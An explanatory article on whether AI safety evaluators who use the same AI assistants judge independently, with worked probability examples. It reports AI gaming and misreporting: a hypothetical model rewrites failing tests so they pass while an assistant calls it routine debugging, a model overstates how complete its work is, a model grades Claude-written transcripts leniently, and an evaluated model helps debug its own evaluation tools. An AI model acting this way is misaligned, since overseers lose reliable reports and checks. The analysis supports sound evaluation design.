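# Independent human judgment among evaluators who use the same AI systems

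## What does it mean for evaluators to judge independently?

Evaluator independence is the degree to which people who judge the same thing do so without a common source of error. It matters in AI safety because the people who judge whether AI systems are safe now do much of their reading, coding and writing with AI systems, often the same ones. If several reviewers agree that a system is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence when a single mistake could have misled them all.

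Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that developers then train further to follow instructions. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (for example, whether it lies, cheats on tasks or evades oversight), rather than how much it can do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is structured roughly this way. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

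Suppose a laboratory asks nine reviewers whether its new model is safe to release. Some work for the laboratory, some for a government institute and some for an outside auditor. They receive a draft safety case and several thousand logs of the model carrying out test tasks, far more than anyone could read in the time available. All nine use the same AI assistant to read the logs, write analysis code and draft their notes, and all nine conclude that the model is safe. But in a few dozen of the logs, the model had rewritten a failing test so that it would pass, and the assistant's summaries describe this as routine debugging. The reviewers all reached the same wrong conclusion, even though none of them copied another or had a reason to favour the laboratory.

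### Who evaluates AI systems

An evaluator here is a person whose judgment counts towards a conclusion about an AI system. Developers describe many of these people in system cards, documents published alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, mentions crowd workers who help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. Specialists in biology and chemistry probed the model for help with weapons, and METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, examined its ability to do AI research. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists tests by government evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

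Evaluators' independence matters much more because safety can't be measured directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to cause serious harm and then watch what it does. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws, and then decide how much the proxies reveal. The paper calls a task crisp when people can verify success and experts reliably agree, as in writing the code for an experiment. Deciding what the experiment implies about a model's alignment is a fuzzy task, meaning that the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ.

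Recent evaluations contain much of this fuzziness. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, chemistry experts rated how much the model would help someone develop a weapon on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out a dangerous degree of research automation, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

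Numbers that look like measurements can also depend on judgment. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for "evaluation awareness", the recognition that it is being tested, in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the figure comes from a judge model that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A 6 means that readings of the model's internal activity connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A person or model has to decide what counts as a connection before anyone can calculate the percentage.

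Careful people can also reach different conclusions from much the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Three meanings of independence

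People use the word "independent" for at least three properties of a panel, and a panel can have one of them without the others.

One is *working apart*: evaluators give their verdicts before they see anyone else's. This protects against herding, which means following what others have said or done instead of using one's own information. Anthropic tried to arrange something similar when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, telling the model to avoid reading or anchoring on discussion of earlier reviews of the same kind. But working apart only blocks influence between evaluators. It doesn't correct a mistaken idea that each of them already had or got from the same assistant.

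Independence can also mean *having no stake in the result*, which is what people usually have in mind when they call an auditor independent. METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's blog report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment. Anthropic did supply free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use, and METR spent them mostly on data analysis. An auditor can therefore take no payment from a developer and still use the developer's model to analyze part of its evidence. There is no sign that this distorted METR's findings, and the disagreement over the warning threshold counts against the idea that METR simply adopted Anthropic's view. But the absence of payment doesn't establish whether METR's judgment was independent.

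The remaining property is *statistical independence*, which means that, given the true answer, knowing one judge's error doesn't help you predict another's. Suppose the model our nine reviewers are judging is unsafe. If learning that one reviewer missed the problem makes you think it more likely that another missed it too, their errors are not independent. The qualification "given the true answer" is necessary because good judges' verdicts always correlate to some extent, since the judges are looking at the same facts.

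The value of nine opinions depends on their statistical independence, because a panel with correlated errors provides less information than its size suggests. Working apart and having no stake in the outcome help largely because they remove some causes of shared error, but neither is strictly necessary. For example, a laboratory's employee and a fierce critic of the laboratory both have a stake in the outcome, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

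### Agreement and error correlation

Counting how often judges disagree doesn't measure their independence, because accurate judges agree by being right. Two perfect judges would agree every time and have no errors to correlate.

Suppose three pairs of reviewers each mark 100 logs as harmful or harmless, and someone later establishes the true answers. Within each pair, the two reviewers make the same number of mistakes.

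| Pair | Logs each gets right | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | Agreement | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| C and D | 70 | 61 | 18 | 21 | 82% | 0.57 |
| E and F | 70 | 49 | 42 | 9 | 58% | 0 |

The last column follows from a short formula. If each judge is wrong at rate *e*, and the two are wrong together at rate *b*, the error correlation is (*b* − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*)). The term *e*² is how often both would be wrong by coincidence. C and D each err on 30% of the logs, so coincidence would produce 9 joint errors in 100. They have 21, which gives 0.12 / 0.21, or about 0.57. (If harmful logs are harder to judge than harmless ones, an analyst should do the sum separately for each kind.)

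A and B agree in 82 cases, and so do C and D, but A and B are right in 81 of theirs while C and D are right in only 61. E and F are individually no more accurate than C and D and agree far less often, in 58 cases, but they are right in 49 of them. Their agreement is therefore more reliable than that of C and D (84% correct compared with 74%).

Agreement can also come from how often each judge says yes. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on testing AI applications before release, includes a trial in which two people assessed 60 test cases without seeing the verdicts of an automated pass-or-fail gate. One of them agreed with the gate on 63.3% of the cases. But kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two judges would reach by chance given how often each passes a case, was 0.000. The gate had passed 40 of the 60 cases, and the figures imply that this evaluator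 passed 54. A person who passes nearly everything will often match a gate that passes most things, even if neither verdict depends on what is in the case. Kappa doesn't measure error correlation either, because it compares the judges' verdicts only with each other, not with the correct answers.

In a real release decision, the true answers are usually unknown, at least until much later. Researchers can measure error correlation in experiments where they know the answers, but for an actual panel they have to infer it. The reasons evaluators give provide some evidence. METR (2026), reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible" but disputed several of the supporting subclaims. Two evaluators who reach the same conclusion by partly different reasoning are less likely to have reached it through the same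 mistake, though they may still share an assumption that neither questioned.

### How AI systems reach a reviewer's judgment

*Shared exposure* means that several evaluators use the same AI system, or closely related ones, during the task or habitually before it. This use can influence their judgments in different ways, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The most obvious way a shared assistant can influence evaluators is through advice on the case at hand. A reviewer asks the assistant what happened in a log, and the answer shapes the verdict. Nine people who ask in nine different ways may still get the same answer. Anthropic reports that in the biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.1, both experts and generalists found that the model converged on the same design however they prompted it. The same tests suggest that knowledge gives some protection, because users who knew how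 to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A panel whose nine members all had the same gap in their knowledge would get little of that protection.

Using an AI system for a long time can also leave evaluators with habits and concepts that persist after they stop using it, which is called carry-over. A reviewer who has spent a year letting an assistant sort transcripts into "deception", "confusion" and "ordinary error" may keep thinking in those categories without the assistant. Writing down a verdict before opening the assistant would keep its advice on the case from influencing that verdict, but wouldn't undo the habit. The same long use also teaches people what a model gets wrong. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly because those researchers had worked with it every day and had seen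 it state guesses as facts and exaggerate how complete its work was.

Evaluators sometimes use the model they are evaluating as their assistant. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in this way influence the tools meant to measure it. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. That reasoning is a little circular, since some of the evidence had passed through infrastructure the model had helped debug, though Anthropic also drew on its general experience of models trained in the same way.

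This route matters even if the model has no hidden goals. The same defect in training might lead it both to misbehave and to misread the logs of its misbehaviour, and the tool would then fail on exactly the cases where reviewers most need it. A milder version of the problem arises with closely related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which it had not seen in a model since Claude Opus 4.7. Such leniency is not inevitable, however. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft assessment of Mythos 5.1, it called the draft accurate but pointed out omissions, including gaps in the stated list of the audit's blind spots.

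### What shared exposure might add

Reviewers who don't use AI may not make independent errors either. A common cause is anything that influences several judges at once, and the nine reviewers had many in common before anyone opened the assistant. They had read many of the same papers and learned the same tests, and all their logs came from one laboratory.

Dependence on the developer's evidence is a common cause in practice as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the published version have to take METR's reading of that evidence largely on trust. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the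 strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on internal testing frameworks or very large computing budgets. It added that such practices are common across the industry. If results like these contain an error, every outside reviewer who accepts them inherits it, whatever software the reviewer uses.

The question is whether shared exposure to the assistant makes evaluators' errors more correlated than shared training and evidence already make them. The nine reviewers should therefore be compared with the same nine people, with the same education and logs, working without the assistant, rather than with nine imaginary judges whose errors are unrelated. The assistant could make the reviewers' errors more alike, as it did with the rewritten tests. It could also make them less alike, for instance by flagging a mistake that their training had taught all of them to make. Or it could make each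 reviewer more accurate while making the remaining mistakes more similar, in which case the panel as a whole might do better or worse.

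## What does a panel lose when its members share errors?

Suppose first that the nine reviewers make independent errors, and that each is right 70% of the time about whether the model is safe. If the laboratory goes with the majority, the panel will be right about 90.1% of the time.

This gain comes from the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, which concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every member is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then a larger group is right more often than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly *k* are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from nine.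 Adding these chances for *k* from five to nine gives a 90.1% chance that the majority is right. The majority is wrong only when at least five reviewers make a mistake on the same case, which rarely happens when their errors are independent.

The theorem requires votes to be statistically independent, and working separately doesn't guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts, and even noise and heat among the common causes that can correlate votes.

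Independent reviewers also disagree more than people might expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel will split, meaning that at least two members vote each way. Twenty independent advisers who are each 90% accurate almost always produce a correct majority, but they split about 61% of the time. By the same formula, our nine reviewers would split in about 80% of cases and be unanimous in only 4%. If nine people with this record all agree, either the case was easy, they had something in common, or something fairly unlikely happened.

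### How many judges is a panel worth?

When reviewers estimate a quantity instead of voting, such as the share of logs in which the model tampered with a test, the panel's answer is usually the average of their estimates. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low.

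The simplest case takes only a little algebra. Suppose the errors of *n* judges all have variance *s*² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and each pair of judges has error correlation *r*. The error of their average then has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *k* independent judges it would be *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

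Nine judges are worth nine independent judges if the correlation *r* is 0, but only one if it is 1. With *r* = 0.3, they are worth 9/3.4, or about 2.6. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, or about 3.3, so adding reviewers could never make this panel worth four independent ones. But if the laboratory could reduce the correlation to 0.1, the original nine would be worth five.

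The formula assumes that the judges are equally precise and equally correlated, and it leaves out any constant error they share. If an assistant leads every reviewer to underestimate tampering by four percentage points in every evaluation, this doesn't change how much their errors vary or how correlated they are, but averaging their estimates won't remove the four points.

Another piece of algebra covers this kind of error as well, since it applies to a single case and needs no assumptions about probability:

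(average estimate − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − average estimate)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1995 for groups of neural networks, and the social scientist Scott Page popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from writing each person's error as the crowd's error plus that person's difference from the average estimate, then squaring and taking the mean. The cross term disappears because the differences add up to zero.

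Suppose the model tampered with tests in 10% of the logs, and three reviewers working alone estimate 4%, 7% and 13%. Their average is 8%, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The average individual squared error is 18 and the diversity is 14. Now suppose they use an assistant that overlooks some of the tampering, and they estimate 5%, 6% and 7%. The average individual squared error falls slightly, to 16.7, but diversity falls to 0.7, so the crowd's squared error rises to 16.

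Seeking disagreement for its own sake may make a panel less accurate. A reviewer who guesses at random adds diversity but also adds individual error, and the error may have the larger effect.

### A shared adviser, worked through

The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose our nine reviewers, each 70% accurate alone, all consult an AI adviser that is right in 85% of cases. In each case, each reviewer adopts the adviser's answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges alone. The reviewers don't confer, and their own mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's.

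When the adviser is right, a reviewer is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When the adviser is wrong, a reviewer can be right only by judging alone, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The reviewers are independent within each kind of case, so Condorcet's calculation applies to each separately.

| | Adviser right (85% of cases) | Adviser wrong (15% of cases) | All cases |
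|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is right | 88% | 28% | 79% |
| The majority of nine is right | 99.8% | 7.6% | 86.0% |

Each reviewer's accuracy has risen from 70% to 79%, but the panel's has fallen from 90.1% to 86.0%. Any two reviewers are now both wrong in 9% of cases, compared with 0.21², or 4.4%, if their errors were independent. By the formula given earlier, the error correlation is 0.0459/0.1659, or about 0.28.

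The change in the panel's accuracy has two parts. A panel of nine independent reviewers who were each 79% accurate would be right 97.6% of the time, so the improvement in individual accuracy adds about 7.5 percentage points. The dependence penalty subtracts about 11.6 points. This penalty is the difference between the accuracy the panel would have if its members erred independently and the accuracy it has. The panel is now less accurate than a panel of three equally accurate independent reviewers, which would be right 88.6% of the time.

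The penalty is hard to notice from inside the panel. With the adviser, the reviewers are unanimous in 28% of cases rather than 4%, and about one unanimous verdict in 35 is wrong rather than about one in 2,000. Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the votes cannot tell a wrong unanimous verdict from a right one.

A more accurate adviser could help the panel. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, the panel is right with probability 0.998*a* + 0.076(1 − *a*), which reaches 90.1% when *a* is about 89.5%. Above that level the adviser improves the panel's accuracy, and one that was right 95% of the time would raise it to about 95.2%. An individual reviewer, though, benefits from any adviser that is right more than 70% of the time. Between 70% and 89.5%, the adviser makes each reviewer more accurate but the panel less accurate, and a laboratory that tests the tool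 on one reviewer at a time would not detect the panel's loss.

The panel's accuracy also depends on how often reviewers adopt the adviser's answer. When the adviser is 85% accurate, the panel does best, at 91.3%, if each reviewer adopts its answer about 15% of the time. The benefit is gone by the time that rate reaches just under 30%. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, describe a similar result by Mulligan (2024), who modelled an opinion leader whose influence makes voters both more competent and more dependent. Mulligan found that unlimited influence is never optimal.

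These figures also depend on reviewers being unable to tell good advice from bad. In the example, they accept 60% of the adviser's answers, whether right or wrong. If they still accepted 60% of the right answers but fewer than about 37% of the wrong ones, the panel would do better with the adviser than without it. That is hard to achieve, but people with relevant knowledge may manage it.

The other doubtful assumption is that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the reviewers' own. An AI system may well fail on the same logs that confuse people. Suppose unaided reviewers are right only half the time on the cases the adviser gets wrong, and slightly more than 70% of the time on the rest, so that their average stays the same. The unaided panel is then right 87.3% of the time and the assisted panel 85.2%. The loss is about half as large as it is when the mistakes are independent, because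 the reviewers would have missed many of those cases anyway. A shared adviser therefore does the most damage when it is wrong about cases the panel would have got right.

The adviser's answer can still help the panel. If the nine reviewers judged alone and the laboratory then counted the adviser's answer as two extra votes, the majority would be right about 93.8% of the time. With the same adviser and reviewers, accuracy is 86.0% when the adviser's answer replaces some of the reviewers' own judgments. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller arrangement of this kind, in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person breaks any tie.

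### Why more reviewers may not help

A laboratory that was worried about the 86% might add reviewers. If they all use the same adviser, this achieves almost nothing.

| Number of reviewers | Majority right, judging alone | Majority right, with the shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.8% |
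| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 85% |

The adviser helps panels of up to five people but harms panels of seven or more, because larger panels benefit more from independent judgment. The right-hand column approaches 85%, the adviser's own accuracy, because a very large panel is right exactly when the adviser is.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) prove that shared influences can limit a majority's accuracy, however many people vote. They treat votes as independent only once everything that influences several voters, including the evidence and the circumstances, has been fixed. Some combinations of these influences make a problem easy, so that each voter is more likely right than wrong, while others make it hard because they mislead people. In one of their examples, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative, and adding more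 doctors who read the same result doesn't help. In their theorem, every voter is right with probability *p* on an easy problem and 1 − *p* on a hard one. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy converges on the share of problems that are easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes this by saying that the group "cannot beat the facts", which include any misleading source the voters share.

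In this theorem, larger groups still do better as long as easy problems outnumber hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend that condition by arguing that people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions. This argument works for a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but less well for someone who judges whether AI systems have hidden goals and may not learn the answer for years, if ever.

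Larger groups can also do worse. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal follows either a cue it samples itself or a cue they all perceive alike, and the group chooses by majority vote. The shared-adviser example has the same structure, with a reviewer's own judgment as the private cue and the AI's answer as the common one.

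In their model, a growing group approaches perfect accuracy only if the share of members who follow the private cue is greater than 1/(2*q*), where *q* is how often that cue is right. For reviewers who are right 70% of the time, this share is about 71%. The common cue can therefore determine a large group's decision even when only a minority follow it. If 30% of a very large panel adopt an adviser's wrong answer and seven in ten of the other members are right, only 49% of all votes are correct.

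When the adviser is wrong, small panels have an advantage because their makeup varies more by chance. Sometimes enough members judge alone and get the answer right to outvote the rest. This happens in 10.2% of such cases with seven reviewers and 7.6% with nine. When the adviser is right, adding the two reviewers raises the panel's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.8%. Overall accuracy peaks at seven because, weighted by how often each situation occurs, the loss from adding two more reviewers is slightly larger than the gain.

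Kao and Couzin's conclusion is compatible with that of Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who proved in a companion paper that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorems apply only when misleading circumstances are no more common than equally strong helpful ones. The adviser example does not meet this condition, because reviewers are 28% accurate in the bad cases but never 72% accurate in the good ones. They note in *Independent Opinions?* that, when this condition fails, larger crowds can do worse even if most problems are easy.

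These numbers make only a weak practical case for small panels. Seven reviewers are right 86.1% of the time and an unlimited number 85%, and a small panel has other disadvantages, such as covering fewer logs. Kao and Couzin also report that accuracy kept rising towards certainty in only 31% of the combinations of settings they considered, but this is a share of mathematical possibilities and doesn't show how often such conditions occur among animals or reviewers. Still, the arithmetic shows that a laboratory shouldn't treat fifty reviewers who use one assistant as much stronger evidence than five.

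### What pairwise correlation misses

The error correlation of 0.28 describes pairs of reviewers, but whether a majority vote is correct depends on how many reviewers are wrong at once. Two panels with the same pairwise correlation can differ greatly in how often most of their members are wrong at once.

In two hypothetical panels of three, every reviewer is 70% accurate and every pair has an error correlation of 0.29. The table gives the number of cases out of 100.

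| Panel | Nobody wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Q | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

In both panels, each reviewer makes 30 mistakes, and each pair shares 15 of them. In Panel P, all three reviewers are wrong on the same 15 cases, so the majority is right in the other 85. That is better than three independent reviewers, whose majority would be right in 78.4 cases on average. In Panel Q, every mistake is shared by exactly two reviewers, so the majority is wrong each time. The panel is right in only 55 cases, while each member alone would be right in 70.

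When the members disagree, the majority is always right in P and always wrong in Q. P's errors are all unanimous, so no member objects when P is wrong. If one objection is enough to trigger a closer look at a serious problem, Q could be the more useful panel despite its poor voting record.

Real panels are unlikely to be this extreme, but Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proved that, for juries of any size, there are patterns of voting in which the majority's accuracy doesn't depend on pairwise correlations. A single formula for accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how groups of three or more jurors vote together. In their main model, Kaniovski and Zaigraev set every correlation among three or more jurors to zero. Positive pairwise correlation then always reduces the jury's accuracy, sometimes to below that of one juror.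 However, their model can't represent nine equally accurate jurors with a correlation above 0.25. The panel with the shared adviser has a correlation of 0.28 and falls outside the model because one adviser's mistake can mislead all nine members at once.

Pairwise figures are still informative about large panels. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about ever-larger juries still holds when votes are somewhat dependent, provided that the average correlation between them is low enough. For a panel of nine, it is safer to record how often five or more reviewers are wrong on the same case, because that is when the majority is wrong.

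### Hard cases also correlate errors

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers share no adviser and have never influenced one another, because some cases are harder than others and people tend to make their mistakes on the hard ones.

Suppose that half the logs are easy, with each reviewer right 90% of the time, and half are so obscure that each reviewer is right only 50% of the time. The reviewers judge every log independently. Their average accuracy is still 70%, as before, but two reviewers are both wrong in 13% of cases, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were uncorrelated, which gives an error correlation of 0.19. The majority of nine is almost always right on the easy logs and right half the time on the obscure ones, so its overall accuracy is about 75% instead of 90.1%.

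Difficulty is a common cause in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense. The panel does lose accuracy, but removing the assistant wouldn't restore it. In this example, an analyst who found a correlation of 0.19 among AI users and blamed the AI would be wrong. The same caution applies to panels that agree too often. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often a panel splits with how often an equally accurate, independent panel would, and they call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". They count it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for case difficulty and differences in the judges' accuracy.

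When all the reviewers have used the same assistant, a log's difficulty has to be measured from the errors of people who judged the same log without it. Counting the assisted reviewers' errors will make a log look hard if the assistant misled them, even if people would have found it easy on their own. Adjusting for difficulty will then hide the assistant's effect.

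## How independent were crowds and expert panels before AI?

Before AI assistants, people judging the same question already influenced one another, read the same evidence and learned the same methods. Research on these sources of shared error indicates how far real panels were from Condorcet's independent jurors. It also helps explain why a common influence sometimes harms and sometimes improves a group's judgment.

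### Information cascades

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for each person to copy earlier decisions, whatever their own evidence suggests. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* introduced the idea in 1992. In both models, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence behind those decisions.

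Suppose our nine reviewers vote aloud, one at a time, on whether the model is safe. At the start, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has read different logs, each reviewer's logs point to the right answer 70% of the time, and everyone knows this.

The first reviewer has only their own logs to go on and votes accordingly. Suppose they vote "safe". The second reviewer can infer that the first one's logs indicated that the model is safe. If the second reviewer's own logs indicate the same, they also vote "safe". If those logs indicate the opposite, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model the second reviewer tosses a coin.

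Now suppose the second vote is also "safe", but the third reviewer's logs suggest that the model is unsafe. If the model is safe, the chance of two "safe" votes is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, where 0.85 is the 70% chance that the second reviewer's logs agree plus half of the 30% chance that they don't. If the model is unsafe, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The third reviewer's own logs would point to "unsafe" with probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The probability that the model is safe is therefore

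0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 57%

The third reviewer votes "safe", against their own evidence, and is right to do so if the aim is to cast a correct vote.

The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have voted "safe" in any case, so they learn nothing from the third vote. They are in the same position as the third reviewer and make the same decision, as do the remaining five. Someone who then counts nine "safe" votes should be only about 75% confident that the model is safe, the same as after the first two votes. Nine "safe" votes cast in secret would have justified more than 99.9% confidence.

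If the first two reviewers disagree, their votes cancel out and the third starts afresh. This rarely goes on for long. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%. They also give the probability that a cascade settles on the wrong answer. When each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, it is eventually

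(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

For *p* = 0.7 this is 24.7%. Our nine reviewers would reach a correct majority about 75.3% of the time if they voted in sequence, compared with 90.1% if they voted secretly. The reviewers and logs are the same in both cases, but when they vote in sequence, most of what the later reviewers know doesn't affect the result.

In Banerjee's best-known example, people choosing between two restaurants slightly favour A at first, but 99 out of 100 then receive private evidence that B is better. Suppose the one person whose evidence favours A chooses first and goes there. The next person infers that the first had evidence for A, which cancels out their own evidence for B, so they follow the initial preference and choose A too. Everyone else does the same, and nobody goes to B even though it is better.

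A better-informed first reviewer can make the panel less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first reviewer is 71% accurate and the others are 70% accurate. A second reviewer whose logs point to the opposite answer now follows the first instead of tossing a coin, because the first reviewer's evidence is slightly stronger. All nine votes then match the first, and the panel is right 71% of the time rather than 75.3%. Now suppose an AI adviser known to be 85% accurate answers first. Reviewers who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, and who want only to be right individually, will all adopt its answer. The panel will be right 85% of the time, which is better than any member alone but worse than nine secret votes.

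These results depend on people seeing others' decisions but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a case in which people can see everyone's private signals. In that case, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the group's behaviour, because each new person's signal adds to the shared evidence even when that person goes along with the majority. Cascades are also fragile, since everyone can work out that they are based on little information. In the example, a single public test that was right 80% of the time and indicated that the model was unsafe would reverse nine unanimous votes.

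Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Participants didn't know which urn was in use. Each privately saw one ball drawn from it, heard the earlier participants' guesses about the urn, and then announced their own. They were paid for correct guesses. When the first few guesses favoured one urn, later participants usually followed them even if their own ball suggested the other.

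People may copy less than the theory recommends, and for different reasons. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate rational updating from simpler habits, in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better than Bayesian reasoning did. Following this rule makes some individuals less accurate, but it helps the group because later people can learn more from a decision that reflects private evidence. A reviewer who trusts their own reading of the logs even when others disagree may help a panel for the same reason.

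### Seeing other people's estimates

A cascade is an extreme case, because votes have only two values and each person speaks once. When people give estimates, they can move partway towards other people's, and the group can revise its estimates several times.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zürich, in groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders were officially registered in Switzerland in 2006. They gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones. For two questions they learned nothing about anyone else's estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every member's estimates.

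The researchers used the geometric mean to represent a group's view because the ordinary average performed badly. The true number of murders was 198. A few enormous guesses raised the average first estimate to 838, while the geometric mean was 174.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates became much less diverse, but the group's collective error did not change significantly. The true answer was also nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers counted how many of the twelve estimates lay on each side of the true answer, and seeing others' estimates lowered the smaller count by about one. It also made the students more confident than revising their answers alone did.

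The word "undermine" in the title is stronger than these results require. Collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average, and individual students improved too. By the identity given earlier, if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, individual error must fall by the same amount. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a reanalysis of the Lorenz data confirmed this. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also calls it surprising that feedback brought no gain, since an earlier experiment had found that statistics or arguments from other participants improved accuracy.

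After the exchange, the students' agreement was no longer useful evidence that they were right. Before it, a narrow range of estimates would have suggested that the question was easy or that the group knew the answer. Afterwards, the range was narrow even when the group was wrong, and the students were more confident. This matters for a safety panel because a decision-maker often has only the panel's agreement and confidence to go by.

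### Experiments in which exchange helped

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked whether the effect of sharing estimates depends on who sees whose estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise.

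The 1,040 people in the network conditions worked in groups of 40. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who saw only that person's estimate. A further 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

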